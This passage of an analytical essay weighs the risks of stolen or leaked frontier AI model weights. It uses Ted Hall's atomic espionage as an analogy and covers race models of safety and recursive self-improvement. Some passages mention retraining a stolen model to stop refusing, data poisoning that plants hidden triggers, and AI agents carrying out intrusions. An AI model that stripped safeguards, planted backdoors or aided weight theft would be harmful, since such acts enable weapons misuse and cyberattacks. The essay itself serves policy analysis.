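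He also thought the companies' lists of flaws would tempt thieves. AI developers have found thousands of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and Anthropic had not released its full list because there were too many to deal with. A list like this is more like Hall's piece of paper than a file of weights, because it is small, a competent hacker could use it immediately, and it loses value as people fix the flaws.

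Software flaws can take a long time to fix because some systems are hard to shut down for updates, and a faulty update can crash the computers that install it. Attackers can also study a new fix to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it, and AI makes this quicker. A stolen Mythos could give China several months of finding flaws that its own models would miss, and some of those flaws would remain unfixed after Mythos was out of date.

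China can already use American models for hacking without stealing them. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with a different job, to attack real organisations. The methods were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many, which Lohn thinks weakens defences that rely on several imperfect layers. Americans learned of the campaign because the attacker was using Anthropic's models. If China ran stolen weights on its own chips, no American AI company would see the attack.

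Better hacking could also help China get know-how. A stolen design for a machine that prints advanced chips is not enough to keep the machine running, because much of the necessary experience is in its engineers' heads. Lohn points out that companies are now writing such knowledge down for their AI agents to use, which lets hackers steal more of it. If he is right, tacit knowledge may protect companies that rely heavily on AI less than it protected bomb programmes.

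Lohn himself said in April that the danger of AI greatly improving China's intrusions was "more hypothetical than realized", and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that models can carry out serious intrusions, but not how much a state with its own skilled hackers would gain from a slightly better model.

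China also has reasons to be wary of stolen weights. Its government worries about depending on foreign technology and about hidden triggers, and Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant one. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China gives its models away to reach as many users as possible. A stolen model would be little help with that. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and use it to recognise a stolen copy, so China would risk exposure by publishing it.

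China would therefore benefit most from using stolen weights in secret. It could use them for hacking and research, and to produce training data for models it could openly call its own. That would be a real gain, but China still couldn't run nearly as many copies as the United States.

### A state or group with no programme

A state that could never train a frontier model can still download a free model, so stealing a frontier model gives it only the difference in ability between them. That difference is larger if the stolen model can do things that no free model can, as may be true of Mythos.

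Model weights would help a state with no major AI project much more than research secrets would. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario about the race to build advanced AI, Russian spies routinely steal American companies' algorithmic secrets but get little use from them, because Russia has no such project. They also try to steal the leading model's weights, but fail because they started too late.

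A state with few skilled hackers might gain more from the extra labour than from how capable the model is. By the earlier estimate, 80 servers can run 10,000 copies. If each copy can keep trying ordinary methods against many targets, a small intelligence service could attack far more organisations than its staff could manage. However, it could do much of this with a free model, so only part of the improvement would come from the leak.

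Banerjee lists misuse as another motive. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, then use it for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. The number of copies hardly matters for the last two. A terrorist group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy that gives the right answer, so the shortage of chips that limits a state's use of a model would not stop the group.

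Such a group would probably not steal the weights itself. Banerjee thinks the thieves to worry about are states, which could sell copies, perhaps for more than $100 million. He doubts the market is large, though, because free models are nearly as good and he expects only countries racing to build advanced AI to buy copies. A thief also couldn't make much money by selling access to the public, because the original developer has more chips and can run the model more cheaply.

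A buyer of leaked weights would have to trust the seller, as Moscow had to trust its spies, but could test the weights in an afternoon. By then the seller would have lost control of them, because the buyer could sell copies too.

### Weights published to everyone

A leaker who objects to secrecy on principle might publish the weights online. Banerjee thinks outside hackers with this motive are unlikely to be able to steal them. A state could steal them but would have little reason to publish them, since that would reveal the theft and give its rivals the model. An employee who could already read the weights would not need to be a skilled hacker and might not care about either consequence.

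Publishing a model's weights would help China about as much as stealing them would, without the risk of spying. But everyone else would get the model too, so China would gain on the United States without gaining on India or Russia. The company that built the model would lose customers to people offering it more cheaply. Thousands of groups would become somewhat stronger, and no single government would necessarily gain an advantage over the others.

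Nobody could undo a leak of model weights. After Meta's LLaMA leaked, copies were soon running on strangers' laptops and phones, where Meta could not delete them. Once someone has a copy, the company can't stop them from misusing it by cutting off their access, as it could with a customer.

How long the damage lasts depends on the type of danger. A published model's advantage in hacking fades, because defenders gradually fix the flaws it can find and newer models outdo it. Its usefulness for making a biological weapon may not fade at all. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2036, just as a leaked bomb design stays usable, and better models elsewhere would not make those instructions safer.

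Defenders would also have the model, and Lohn thinks AI could help them fix basic mistakes, such as default passwords, that have caused many of the worst breaches. But members of Project Glasswing can already use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and publishing its weights would end that head start. Because people install fixes slowly, attackers would probably benefit more than defenders in the first few months.

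### A model that can do AI research

A stolen model loses its value as other models improve, although a few dangers last, such as help with biological weapons. That might change if the stolen model could improve AI itself. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that even a rival far behind could steal the weights of a model able to do AI researchers' jobs and immediately use it to automate its own research.

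*AI 2027* describes a fictional theft of model weights. China's leading developer is about six months behind OpenBrain, an invented American company. Stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent, but China's leaders think they may get only one chance, so they consider waiting for a better model. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into the servers and copy the model in less than two hours.

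The square in the formula suggests why waiting could make sense. A thief with only one attempt should make it when the gap between the company's best model and the thief's own is widest, which is usually while the best model is still secret. But the theft in the scenario is fictional, and the authors say their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* contains a similar theft of Agent-2, but it borrows the same companies and models, so it adds little independent support.

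*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development, and examines when progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each round of this loop produces a bigger improvement than the last.

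To estimate this, they multiply three numbers and check whether the product is more than one:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they put this at 1.
- **How much better algorithms raise a model's ability.** Making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
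- **How much each extra point raises research productivity.** Nobody has measured this directly, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic has since reported that its engineers think Claude makes them about four times as productive. If that is true, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. This is well short of the 15 per cent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the top of the range in a survey by the research organisation METR, each point raised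 it by about 4 per cent.

The companies' other measurements have all risen, but they are hard to convert into an estimate of research speed. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, an early version of Mythos made a better choice than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

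The threshold is also less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below their 9 per cent estimate. But research effort is probably growing faster too, now that companies use so much compute to run coding models, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the feedback was weak until recently, but not that it will stay weak, and the researchers say it seems to be strengthening.

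The pace of new models might not reveal the change in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of the same loop, concludes that AI development could start to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up. It also concludes that progress can be fast for other reasons, so fast progress does not prove that the loop is strong.

Even if the loop does not sustain itself, a thief gains as long as the stolen model helps the thief's researchers more than their own models do. If the best score rises by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival half a year behind is about seven points behind. If each point raises productivity by 4 to 9 per cent, the stolen model would make the rival's researchers roughly 35 to 80 per cent more productive. The 50 per cent in *AI 2027* is within that range. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers also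 spend much of their time and money on experiments that AI does not make cheaper.

Even a 50 per cent boost to the rival's algorithmic progress would not save much time at present. If the boost faded to nothing over five and a half months, the rival would gain about 1.4 extra months of algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for about 40 per cent of overall progress, so this would save just over two weeks, on top of the five and a half months the theft saves directly.

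But the result depends heavily on how good the model is at research. Banerjee imagines someone stealing an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. The same arithmetic then adds more than four months, nearly doubling the time the theft saves. Stealing such a model could also make the next one easier to build, which would keep the thief close behind for longer.

China would probably get less out of such a model than its developer did. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute on experiments and other work outside final training runs. A model that proposes ten times as many experiments is much less useful to a laboratory that can't run them. Some researchers have also found that better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, a country short of chips could discover good methods but be unable to take full advantage of them.

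Banerjee thinks a stolen research model could help a lagging country "leapfrog" the leader. This seems unlikely while the leader is running the same model on more chips. The thief would catch up to where the leader was on the day of the theft, and then the leader would start to pull away again. Overtaking would be much more plausible if the leader slowed down, for example to fix a safety problem, while the thief carried on.

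If the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself, small leads would grow quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies or countries with similar skills could end up with very different amounts of power. Stealing the weights in time would then matter much more than it does now. Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that a key measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

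### Ted Hall's argument

Some future leakers may believe, as Hall did, that sharing a dangerous technology makes the world safer. In October 1944 he told his Soviet contact, the journalist Sergei Kurnakov, that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that it would not be "subjected to blackmail" at a peace conference. According to Vassiliev, Kurnakov also reported Hall saying that the Soviet Union was the only country anyone could trust with such a weapon, which goes beyond wanting a balance of power.

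Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* gives another motive, Hall's worry that a fascist government might come to power in the United States and use the bomb to dominate the world. In the 1990s Hall claimed that he had planned only a brief contact, but Kurnakov reported that Hall arrived with a written account and offered to keep the Soviets informed about the experiments. Kurnakov had some reason to make his new source look keen, but his report, written at the time, is better evidence than Hall's memory fifty years later.

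Other scientists at Los Alamos sympathised with Hall's view. Most people who think a secret should be shared never share it, but one person who does is enough to leak it. Vassiliev's notes say that Roy Glauber, who shared a room with Hall and later won a Nobel Prize in physics, complained about keeping the bomb secret from the Soviets and said he would tell them if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already done something, Glauber took it all back, and he moved out two weeks later.

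ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) describes a book by the journalist David Lindorff that defends Hall. Lindorff argues that Hall and Fuchs ended the American monopoly and so helped bring about mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hall later suggested that without the Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China.

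Nobody can test this argument, and it has an obvious weakness. The Soviet Union would very probably have built a bomb within a few years anyway, so the spies can be credited only with shortening the American monopoly. The United States did not use the bomb against the Soviets during the four years it had one alone, and the earlier Soviet test may have made Stalin more willing to support the Korean War. Hall might have prevented a war in the early 1950s, or might equally have helped to start one.

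His argument is weaker still for model weights. A bomb deters an enemy while it sits in storage, because both sides know what would happen if someone used it. Model weights are useful only when they are running, and companies and governments run them all day for ordinary work and for hacking. If China and the United States had the same model, each could use it against the other, and neither could threaten enough destruction to make the other stop.

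Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other has. In 1949 American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test, yet some senior officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute that nothing like those filters would detect a very advanced AI. A state that had stolen a model would deter nobody if it kept the model secret, but announcing it would alert the victim, which would then tighten its security.

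Quantity also matters more for models than for bombs. A few bombs that are likely to reach their targets can be enough to deter an attack, even by an enemy with hundreds, but a state that can run ten thousand copies of a model does not have similar leverage over one that can run a million.

Hall also had some idea of where his information was going. The Soviet Union could decide whether to share it, and any country that received the information would still have had to build plants to use it. A government that received stolen weights could pass on a working copy within hours, and so could anyone who stole the weights from that government. Someone who leaked weights would have to trust every later owner of the file as well as the first one.

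His fear of blackmail should still be taken seriously. Rehman mentions the argument that a country with sole control of a superintelligent AI could overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. If that is even roughly right, an AI monopoly would be more dangerous than the American monopoly on the bomb, since the United States had few bombs in the 1940s and could not have occupied the Soviet Union. Other countries would then have good reason to want their own model.

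However, a government or company could reduce this danger without giving anyone the weights. It could let other countries use a model to find and fix flaws in their own networks, much as Project Glasswing does for selected organisations. Countries that depended on this arrangement might reasonably fear losing access in a crisis, but the owner could cut off anyone who misused the model, which a leaker could not do.

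### What a closer race does to safety

Hall thought that reducing the American lead would make the world safer. Mathematical models of technology races mostly suggest the opposite, at least for AI that could cause a disaster if its developers were careless. The best-known is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams compete to build a powerful AI first and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed.

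In a simplified version with two teams, each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the other team is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much each team dislikes the other winning. Both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ, measured in the same units as safety.

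Suppose the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gives up if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

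With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a leak cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 per cent. If discovering the theft also makes the rivals more hostile, raising enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to about 0.13. These numbers are invented, but in this model a smaller lead or greater hostility can only reduce safety, and a theft that the victim discovers may cause both.

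Espionage has made rivals more hostile before. In 1946, while governments were discussing whether to put atomic energy under international control, the public learned that Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviets. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe think this may have reduced the chances of an agreement. In *AI 2027*, the President responds to the theft by ordering cyberattacks on China's main AI developer, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. A leaker who wanted to ease tensions might easily make them worse.

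If the theft stayed secret, the company would not know that its lead had shrunk, so the theft would give it no reason to cut corners on safety. The danger would come from the thief, which would be closer to winning than anyone else realised and might be less careful.

The best support for Hall's view comes from a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. They agree that hostility makes every race more dangerous and that close races are often riskier. But they find an exception when the rivals are very hostile and one is far behind. The follower may then decide its only chance is to abandon safety altogether. If a leak brought it closer, it could compete without taking such a risk.

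This exception does not seem to fit the United States and China now, because a country about half a year behind can hope to catch up by ordinary means. It could fit later if AI began to speed up its own development and the gap grew quickly. A leak might then make the follower less reckless, as long as the theft did not make the leader more reckless.
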